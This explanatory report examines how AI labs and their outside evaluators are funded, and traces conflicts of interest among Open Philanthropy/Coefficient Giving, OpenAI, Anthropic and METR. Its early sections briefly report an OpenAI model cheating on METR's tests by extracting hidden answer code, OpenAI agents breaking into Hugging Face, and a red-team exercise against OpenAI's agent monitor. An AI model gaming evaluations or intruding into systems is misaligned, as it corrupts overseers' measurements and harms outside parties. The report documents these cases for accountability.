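# Shared donors and investors behind AI labs and the organisations that evaluate them

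## How AI labs and their outside evaluators are paid for

Frontier developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. OpenAI and Anthropic fund their work by selling shares and access to their models, while Google funds DeepMind. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test the models or review the companies' safety claims. Most are small, and many are nonprofits funded by donations. Some of their donors also own shares in the labs, have advised them, or are related to people who run them. A shared funder is a donor or investor with money in both a developer and an organisation that evaluates it. The main cases range from a grant to OpenAI that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended in 2017 to a dispute in autumn 2026 over whether METR, a US nonprofit that tests what AI agents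 can do on their own, is independent of Anthropic.

### What outside evaluators do

A lab tests its own models before releasing them, for instance to see whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An outside evaluator can rerun those tests, attack the model using its own methods, or look for flaws in the lab's argument that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says its members hope to confirm that their own testing was sound, get a second opinion reached by different methods, and gain specialist knowledge or extra staff that they lack. The Forum also says that outside assessment cannot replace internal safety work, and it describes the developer as choosing the timing and depth of each assessment.

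Labs also face some outside pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the commitments companies signed around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include support for third-party evaluation, and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires independent assessment in certain circumstances.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.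 The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR did the test under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI's influence over the work came from its control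 of access and confidential information.

### Four ways to pay an evaluator

An AI developer can pay its evaluator a fee. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payments that depend on the outcome and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. A lab that pays for an evaluation wants competent, timely and confidential work, but it also prefers good news to bad. Apollo's rules prevent a lab from paying a bonus for a clean result, but they cannot stop it from taking its next contract elsewhere.

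Koivula and Tlaie illustrate that point with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that the labs pay into a common fund, at perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at 2025 levels. The money would still come from the labs, but the fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no single lab could drop one whose findings it disliked. The nearest existing body, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, started in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of donors in the field.

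Philanthropy is the second source. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), explained the donors' reasoning in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said that government will not move as fast as the technology, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added that people who learn the work at nonprofits could later work for regulators.

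Coefficient gave $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse the breach. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. A donor of this kind wants a particular danger studied, which can also bias an evaluator. An organisation whose backers fear losing control of AI has a reason to keep finding grounds for that fear.

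Governments pay for testing to learn what a model can do before its public release and, in the EU's case, to gather evidence for enforcement. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The EU AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. All three are small teams, and Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes them as needing outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". Private donors cover part of the cost of public testing. Founders Pledge, a donor network, put $500,000 into the evaluator FAR.AI and $200,000 into Apart Research for tests of AI manipulation that the EU office needed.

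Venture capital is the fourth source. Investors buy shares in a commercial testing firm and want them to rise in value, so the firm has to find more customers, and the labs are obvious ones. Venture capital and charitable grants can come from the same funder. Halcyon Futures, which starts new organisations in AI safety and security, offers nonprofits grants of up to $3 million and also makes venture investments of up to $5 million or more, Manifund reports.

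Some evaluators are paid by several kinds of organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists paid work for xAI (model evaluations), Anthropic (a small pilot for a benchmark), the British government, an investment arm of Sequoia Capital and METR, another evaluator.

### Foundations, advisers and pooled funds

Coefficient is a grantmaker whose staff look for grants and advise on them, while another body usually provides the money. The main source is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page just before the organisation was renamed Coefficient, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff. In an account published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna explains that she and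 Moskovitz wanted the research to serve other donors too.

The two bodies were closely connected, though legally separate. Tuna chaired the boards of Open Philanthropy's operating company and its research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sat on both boards.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity legally has the final say but rarely refuses. A pooled fund combines money from several donors for one team to spend. Astralis, a foundation in Britain and Sweden, runs one with well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Both kinds of fund make it harder for outsiders to trace a grant to a person. A US charity that hosts donor-advised funds need not publish which donor advised which grant.

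Many of these fortunes consist of shares. A donor who gives shares to a foundation cannot take them back or keep any gains, but changes in the share price still affect how much the foundation can give. If a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in a lab and gives away 5% of its assets a year, it can make grants of $50 million. If the lab's value doubles, it can give $100 million, and if the value halves, $25 million. A donor who chairs the foundation keeps a say over those sums, and every grantee acquires a stake in the lab's value without having sought one.

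Coefficient adopted a rule in October 2026 for its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that when Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in such companies, they donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. They want their funding of AI policy to be free of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect.

### Ties and conflicts of interest

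Six kinds of tie come up again and again in the disputes over evaluators.

- A grant. An evaluator that lives on one donor's money has reason to keep that donor happy.
- A shareholding, whether the donor's or the evaluator's own. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators recruit from the labs, and that former lab staff often cannot sell their shares until a set period has passed.
- A seat on a board or an advisory role, which brings inside knowledge and, for a director, a legal duty to the organisation.
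- A marriage or shared household, where one partner's job or wealth may ride on the other's decisions.
- A pledge of future wealth. Lab founders and employees have promised to give away shares that they cannot yet sell, and nonprofits may already hope for the money. Such promises are uncertain: two advisers to technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), called the follow-through on the 2010 Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promised away most of their fortunes, underwhelming.
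- Free model access. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, named it herself as a conflicting incentive, alongside gifts from individual lab employees, which METR has since barred.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could lead a reasonable outsider to doubt a judgement, whether or not the tie changed it, so finding one is not an accusation of dishonesty. For example, METR reports that OpenAI's review of the Sol evaluation altered no conclusion. A reader can fully believe this and still see why an outsider would want to know that OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions.

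The test is also a matter of degree. A reasonable outsider would worry more about an evaluator who owns shares in the company being evaluated than about one who once took a small grant from a shareholder.

### How much money there is, and whose

Manifund's estimates, last updated on 1 November 2026, give the yearly sums for AI safety in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
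| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders together | 7 | 33 |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These totals are rough, partly because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient's $1 billion is its 2026 allocation to catastrophic risks of every kind, and the figure for Longview, which mostly advises large donors, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The totals also don't separate evaluation from research,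 policy work and training. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a rise from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 for technical AI safety research alone.

Counting organisations understates the concentration, since the same people fund several of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme that the investor Jaan Tallinn set up to fund work on extreme risks. Tallinn gave $34.1 million to its main round for 2026 and Moskovitz gave $29.0 million. Both men also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar procedure. An evaluator that refuses money from labs still draws on the same few donors. METR's supporters include Longview's pooled funds, Astralis and Schmidt Sciences, and it has received grants on SFF's recommendation.

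Much more money may come from the labs' own shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which would provide about $37 billion a year for all causes if 10% were paid out annually. A narrower model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, counts only the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates that $6.84 billion a year would go to AI safety, strictly defined, about twelve times Manifund's total for 2025. Both estimates depend on the two companies' valuations. TNW infers that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger.

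Many members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good, concluded years ago that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some took safety jobs at labs, others founded or joined organisations that test the labs' models, and the wealthy ones paid for much of this work. Coefficient gave a training programme called MATS a first $250,000 in 2019, and says its alumni now make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Staff also move between funders and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient, left in 2025 and is now on the technical staff of METR, an evaluator. In an unfriendly account, Pirate Wires predicts that the new AI millionaires will entrust their giving to a small group of EA-aligned organisations such as Coefficient and Longview. Smith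 calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to which Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger concedes that the EA label carries "a lot of baggage" and says that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

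## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread over three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, and it created its for-profit arm in 2019. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Elon Musk, its main early donor, gave $38 million over the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the lawsuit he later brought against the company.

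### The case for a partnership

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on a public page that it expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money paid for. It wanted to be close to any organisation outside universities and government that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world), was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It argued that such organisations would be essential to making safety research possible and respectable, and would help shape policy if transformative AI looked close. It also expected the partnership to teach it about the field and introduce it to leading researchers.

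The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy expected this to surprise readers. It explained that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that studied the risks without building anything. It was also comfortable with the share of OpenAI's budget it was funding, because OpenAI had other substantial income.

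OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the broader proposal. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making its systems more capable as well as safer. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one after three years. One question for those reviews was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

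Taking a board seat was a very different way of overseeing a lab from paying an outside evaluator. Karnofsky would see OpenAI from the inside, but he would also owe it a director's legal duties, and his employer was funding the work he was supposed to oversee.

Open Philanthropy noted at the top of the page that OpenAI staff had reviewed it before publication. This seems to have been a normal courtesy, as Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) carried the same kind of note about that institute, a nonprofit working on extreme risks. Such a review lets a grantee catch errors and protect confidential details. It also meant that OpenAI saw the public case for its own grant, including praise for its leaders' values, before the public did. Open Philanthropy did not say whether OpenAI asked for changes.

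### What Open Philanthropy disclosed

Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships in two sentences near the end of the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. Good Ventures published its own short notice of the grant, which gave the terms and the main reason for it but left out these disclosures.

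Open Philanthropy did not discuss on the page whether the ties could have biased the decision, or say that anyone had stepped aside from it. It cited personal ties only as a reason to make the grant, saying it expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs, along with their shared location in San Francisco, to help them communicate.

The advisers' role is a harder problem, because two of them, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, and that it had talked to its advisers again while considering the grant. There was at least one other adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, so Amodei and Christiano may have kept out of these discussions, but the page doesn't make clear whether they did.

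Advisers could affect where money went. In 2015 Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, and Amodei joined the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those 10 would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants. Its staff thought his presence on the panel was probably beneficial, which is a fair reason to have expert advisers, but their influence is also why it matters if one works for a later applicant.

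Critics have quoted the two sentences about OpenAI ever since. They could do so only because Open Philanthropy published them on the grant page.

### The change of August 2017

Five months later Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took most of the old ones off its website. It had already cut back on its in-depth accounts of grants, which it published for most grants until September 2016 and only for some after that, according to *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*.

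Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for the 2017 change. The organisation's thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. The policy also defends grants to people whom staff know, because grant investigators often have close connections in their fields and a ban would, in Open Philanthropy's view, rule out some of its best opportunities. Staff would still disclose relationships internally, and whoever approved the grant would take them into account.

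Open Philanthropy left up a few old disclosures, either because people had already discussed them publicly elsewhere or because they were important to the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure was one of them and was still on the page in November 2025. Open Philanthropy did not say which reason applied to it.

On 12 August 2017, GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted a database query that listed Open Philanthropy's grants and marked which carried a disclosure. There is no evidence that the query prompted the change, but the change made this kind of check impossible for later grants.

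One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, granted that Open Philanthropy had been fairly open about its ties to OpenAI, but contrasted it with foundations that make staff with a conflict of interest withdraw from the decision. The participant wondered whether a firmer rule would have led to different choices. Another said the public might never hear about such ties if a case like the 2017 grant arose again. But one reply called it a stretch to see a conflict of interest in Moskovitz's later investment in Anthropic, since the money had not gone through Open Philanthropy. Another objected to forum members discussing someone's relationship without that person's consent.

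The first objection has since become somewhat weaker. According to a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that was online in August 2025, Open Philanthropy required grant investigators to update a list of their relationships at least once a year, covering relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and sources of financial support. Its lawyers then decided how to handle each serious conflict. They could require the investigator to tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator. One example in the summary was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Under these rules, the lawyers would presumably have reviewed the 2017 ties first.

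The public would still not see the result. In another forum discussion, Moskovitz floated the idea of an appeals board for conflict-of-interest claims. He said the forum filled that role for now, and he thought Open Philanthropy was reasonably responsive to it. The forum can do this only for ties its members know about. They could argue over the OpenAI grant because its disclosure was still public, but since August 2017 they have had to learn of most new ties some other way.

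### Who held the board seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship without comment in 2017.

Helen Toner succeeded Karnofsky, and OpenAI (2021) announced her as a director that September. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group on technology policy. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, and Karnofsky invited her to take his place, according to Wikiwand's *Helen Toner*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry. Open Philanthropy had also funded CSET's creation with a grant of $55 million over five years. OpenAI's announcement mentioned her old job at Open Philanthropy but not the invitation or the source of CSET's money.

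Forum members have disagreed about whether the seat still belonged to Open Philanthropy in any sense. The 2017 page described Karnofsky joining the board but included no right to name a replacement. The three years of payments had ended by the time he left. Toner was probably a director recommended by Open Philanthropy's former head rather than the organisation's representative.

Two other directors had looser connections to the same circle. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that houses effective altruism projects. Adam D'Angelo was a director of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded.

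In November 2023 these three and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. She said the cause was a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than a single act. Press accounts at the time had suggested another trigger. *Who is Helen Toner*, a profile from the week after the firing, reported that her AI safety research at CSET might have set off the clash.

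By Toner's account, OpenAI's chief scientist made the first move towards the dismissal, and nothing in her reported testimony suggests that Open Philanthropy guided her vote. Open Philanthropy is connected to the dismissal through her career and through the man who proposed her for the board.

Altman returned within days, after Microsoft backed him and most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman later rejoined the board after an investigation, and the directors adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy at the same time, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman returns to board after investigation*.

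The trial did not settle who had been right about the firing, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reported that jurors heard Toner and McCauley explain the firing. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

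Christiano, one of the two advisers from the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. He also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He is also a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government's testing body, and the Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

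### Whether the seat gave Open Philanthropy influence

Open Philanthropy was right in 2017 about how important OpenAI would become, but it is much harder to establish whether Karnofsky changed what OpenAI did.

In January 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Holden Karnofsky about the danger that such a grant does harm, in the episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky agreed that OpenAI had sped up AI and added to the hype, and that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions, and he did not count it among the organisation's worse grants.

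Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and urging the other leaders to spend time on them. He also said that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that he was unsure how much anyone could legally share. Neither man named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without the board seat. Confidentiality may explain that, but outsiders still have only the grantmakers' account of what the seat achieved.

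Some critics think the money did harm by helping OpenAI move faster. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would most likely have had to raise money sooner or ask its first donors for more. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down, if anything.

One forum member illustrated the worry with a simple model in which every $1 million OpenAI spent on research had a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Spending $30 million would give a 26% chance of at least one, but how much this money added would depend on what else OpenAI had to spend. It would raise the chance from about 32% to 50% if OpenAI already had Musk's $38 million, but by almost nothing if it already had $1 billion. Defenders of the grant pointed out that the original donors had promised up to $1 billion, and that a lab can raise new money on much smaller successes than a breakthrough.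 The point about new money is stronger, since a promise is worth less than cash and Musk, the main donor, gave only a small part of the $1 billion.

Other critics think the grant was reasonable but that Open Philanthropy should have kept its board seat. By one forum member's count, people worried about AI risk held about half the board's seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later. It isn't clear that Open Philanthropy could have prevented this. The directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and the staff, many of whom held valuable equity, had the power to bring him back.

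Board members were not always kept informed either. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto report that this did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed".

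## Marriages and shared households among funders, lab leaders and evaluators

In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano lived in the same house, as Open Philanthropy disclosed when it recommended its grant to OpenAI. While Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela, the couple lived with Dario, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, METR and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not exist in 2017. Five years later Dario and Daniela ran Anthropic, Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Christiano headed ARC, which housed the team that became METR.

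Mathews and Goldman call Karnofsky and Dario Amodei former roommates but do not say when they stopped living together. The 2017 grant is the only decision known to have been made while they shared a house. For later grants and evaluations, the shared house is mainly evidence of an old friendship. Two marriages are more directly relevant, because the spouses later made decisions about grants, labs and tests.

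### Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei

Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky married in 2017. She became a vice-president at OpenAI while he sat on its board, and left at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic, where she is president. Karnofsky gave up the OpenAI seat in 2021 but stayed at Open Philanthropy until 2024. For about three years, a leader of one of the largest funders of AI safety was married to the president of a lab. Open Philanthropy was not funding Anthropic, but the marriage still mattered because Open Philanthropy paid for research and policy work that could help or hurt the company, and for people who might one day test its models.

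In early 2023 Karnofsky took a leave of absence to look for ways to work on AI safety directly, starting with safety standards for companies. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how he would handle his conflicts of interest, noting that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most relationship disclosures under his leadership. The member added that self-regulation can easily become a show that companies put on to avoid government regulation.

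Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings when he wasn't sure everyone knew about it. He said he might limit himself to giving advice, with no formal powers, or might have to leave the area altogether. He also pointed out that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his, and that nobody could sensibly exclude them. In a separate exchange he declined to publish the size of his wife's holding, saying readers didn't need it to put his views in context.

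The pledge reduces the couple's personal stake but doesn't remove it. If the shares lost $100 million and she kept her promise, the couple would bear $20 million of the loss and charities $80 million. Having spent her career in philanthropy, she might also care about the charities' loss.

After the leave, Karnofsky became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, and while in that post he was also an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's website profile of him disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Open Philanthropy did not offer comparable disclosures for most of its own staff after 2017. The METR profile now describes him as a former adviser but does not give the date he left.

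Much of his work at this time concerned responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to look for early signs of dangerous capabilities and to have protections ready when they appear, or else pause. METR set out the basic components of such policies in September 2023, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications. Karnofsky was therefore helping to design a framework for restraining labs while he worked for a funder, advised an evaluator and was married to a lab's president.

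Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy at the end of April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, that people were confused about this, and that he wanted to leave no doubt about who was deciding on grants. This mattered all the more because of his marriage. But he kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being". A director can still influence a grantmaker's budget and choice of leaders, so the move did not fully separate him from the organisation.

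Adam Scholl, a forum member, commented on the Carnegie post that Karnofsky's conflict of interest seemed more alarming if he was now going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky was among the people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would try to sell the equity. Karnofsky replied two weeks later that his wife had no plans to sell all of it. He said that the decision was hers, and that selling or donating all the shares could affect how Anthropic was governed because they carried voting rights. He also thought a sale would make little difference to his conflict, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He had said publicly, he added, that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and most of what he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

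He is right that selling would not have made him look impartial, but it would have removed one of the two reasons to doubt him, and the easier one to remove. His support for a pause is better evidence of independence because it goes against his financial interest, though it cost him nothing while a pause was unlikely.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman the following month. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. It isn't clear whether he was still on the board of Open Philanthropy by then, or whether he has had any role there since it was renamed Coefficient Giving. If he kept the seat, an Anthropic employee was helping to govern a funder of AI safety groups.

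Karnofsky later led the development of the rewritten policy that Anthropic published in February 2026, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a news site that Coefficient funds. The policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky raised a difficulty with this requirement, writing that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

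METR, one of those nonprofits, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all after its former adviser had joined the company. An adviser who has left has no authority over the reviewers, so this is a much weaker tie than the marriage. The tie would matter more if he had continued to advise METR after January 2025. METR could settle this by giving the date his role ended.

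### Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when AI might match human abilities. The blog Astral Codex Ten later described her 169-page report as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. It also mentioned that Christiano, then her fiancé, had helped her, and the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra* reproduces that passage. They have since married, and their jobs have changed several times.

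| Period | Christiano | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Leads alignment research at OpenAI | Researcher at Open Philanthropy |
| 2021–2022 | Founds and runs ARC, which starts the evaluation team ARC Evals | Researcher at Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Runs ARC and becomes a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | Leaves the Trust in April and joins the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety |
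| 2025 | CAISI | Leaves Open Philanthropy, later joins METR |
| Since September 2026 | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and senior adviser at CAISI | Technical staff at METR |

The first overlap is between a funder and a grantee. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to ARC in 2022, by one forum member's count, while Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and Christiano ran ARC. She was a researcher then, and there is no evidence that she handled the grants. If Open Philanthropy's rules already applied in 2022, they would have required her to stay out of the decision or at least to disclose the relationship to those making it. By 2024 she was in charge of grants of this kind, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed her. Christiano joined the government that spring, which probably reduced the conflict of interest.

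Independently of his marriage, Christiano probably held a seat on METR's board and a trusteeship of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the same time for some months. The Trust's trustees can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first five trustees in September 2023 and said that none of them had a financial stake in the company. That same month ARC announced that its evaluation team would become a separate organisation, and the team took the name METR in December. METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former technical adviser and board member but gives no dates. He left the Trust in April 2024 to join the government.

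The two roles could support each other, since a trustee who understands testing can ask better questions about whether Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously. But a trustee also shares responsibility for how well Anthropic is run, so if METR had found a serious problem there, one of METR's own directors would have had to ask what he and the other trustees had missed.

The couple do not seem to have worked at METR at the same time. He had probably left by the time he entered government, and she joined after leaving Open Philanthropy in 2025.

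The most important tie for evaluation today involves OpenAI. Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI in September 2026, while his wife, Cotra, was working for METR, which tests OpenAI's models. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR did not name its employee in the announcement. Christiano's promised recusal covers only his government role at CAISI, and there seems to be no equivalent public statement about Cotra and OpenAI. METR may well have kept her off that work, but outsiders cannot check.

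### What ordinary practice requires

Institutions usually handle a family tie by having the person disclose it so that others can take it into account, step aside from related decisions (recusal), or move to a job where such decisions don't come up.

Written rules differ mainly in which relationships they cover and who must be told about them. MIT's policy on conflicts in research (2017) defines a researcher's family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children, which leaves out siblings and former housemates. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, requires staff to disclose romantic relationships in grantmaking and hiring or recuse themselves. Its managers must report a relationship with someone in their reporting line within 48 hours.

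Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets a stricter rule for journalists. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may write about its competitors or the industry if the article discloses the tie. Transformer does not disclose friendships. If METR applied the rule on spouses, Cotra could not work on OpenAI evaluations but could evaluate Anthropic, with the tie disclosed in the report.

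Few of these rules involve telling the public. One commenter familiar with technology companies and nonprofits outside effective altruism could not recall seeing a policy of disclosing relationships publicly. By that standard, Open Philanthropy was unusually open in 2017 but not afterwards.

Recusal works well for a grant investigator, whose colleague can take over the file, but less well for a senior leader. Open Philanthropy says its lawyers decide how to handle a serious conflict "in consultation with leadership", and the leadership included Karnofsky until 2024. If he had recused himself from every grant that touched on Anthropic's interests, his own subordinates would have made those decisions, knowing whom he was married to. He would also have had to withdraw from most of the organisation's work on AI. Moving him to another job was more workable, and he gave much the same reason when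 he left.

METR promises on its website to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. MIT's definition would include a spouse's shares, which a test of only the evaluators' own holdings would miss.

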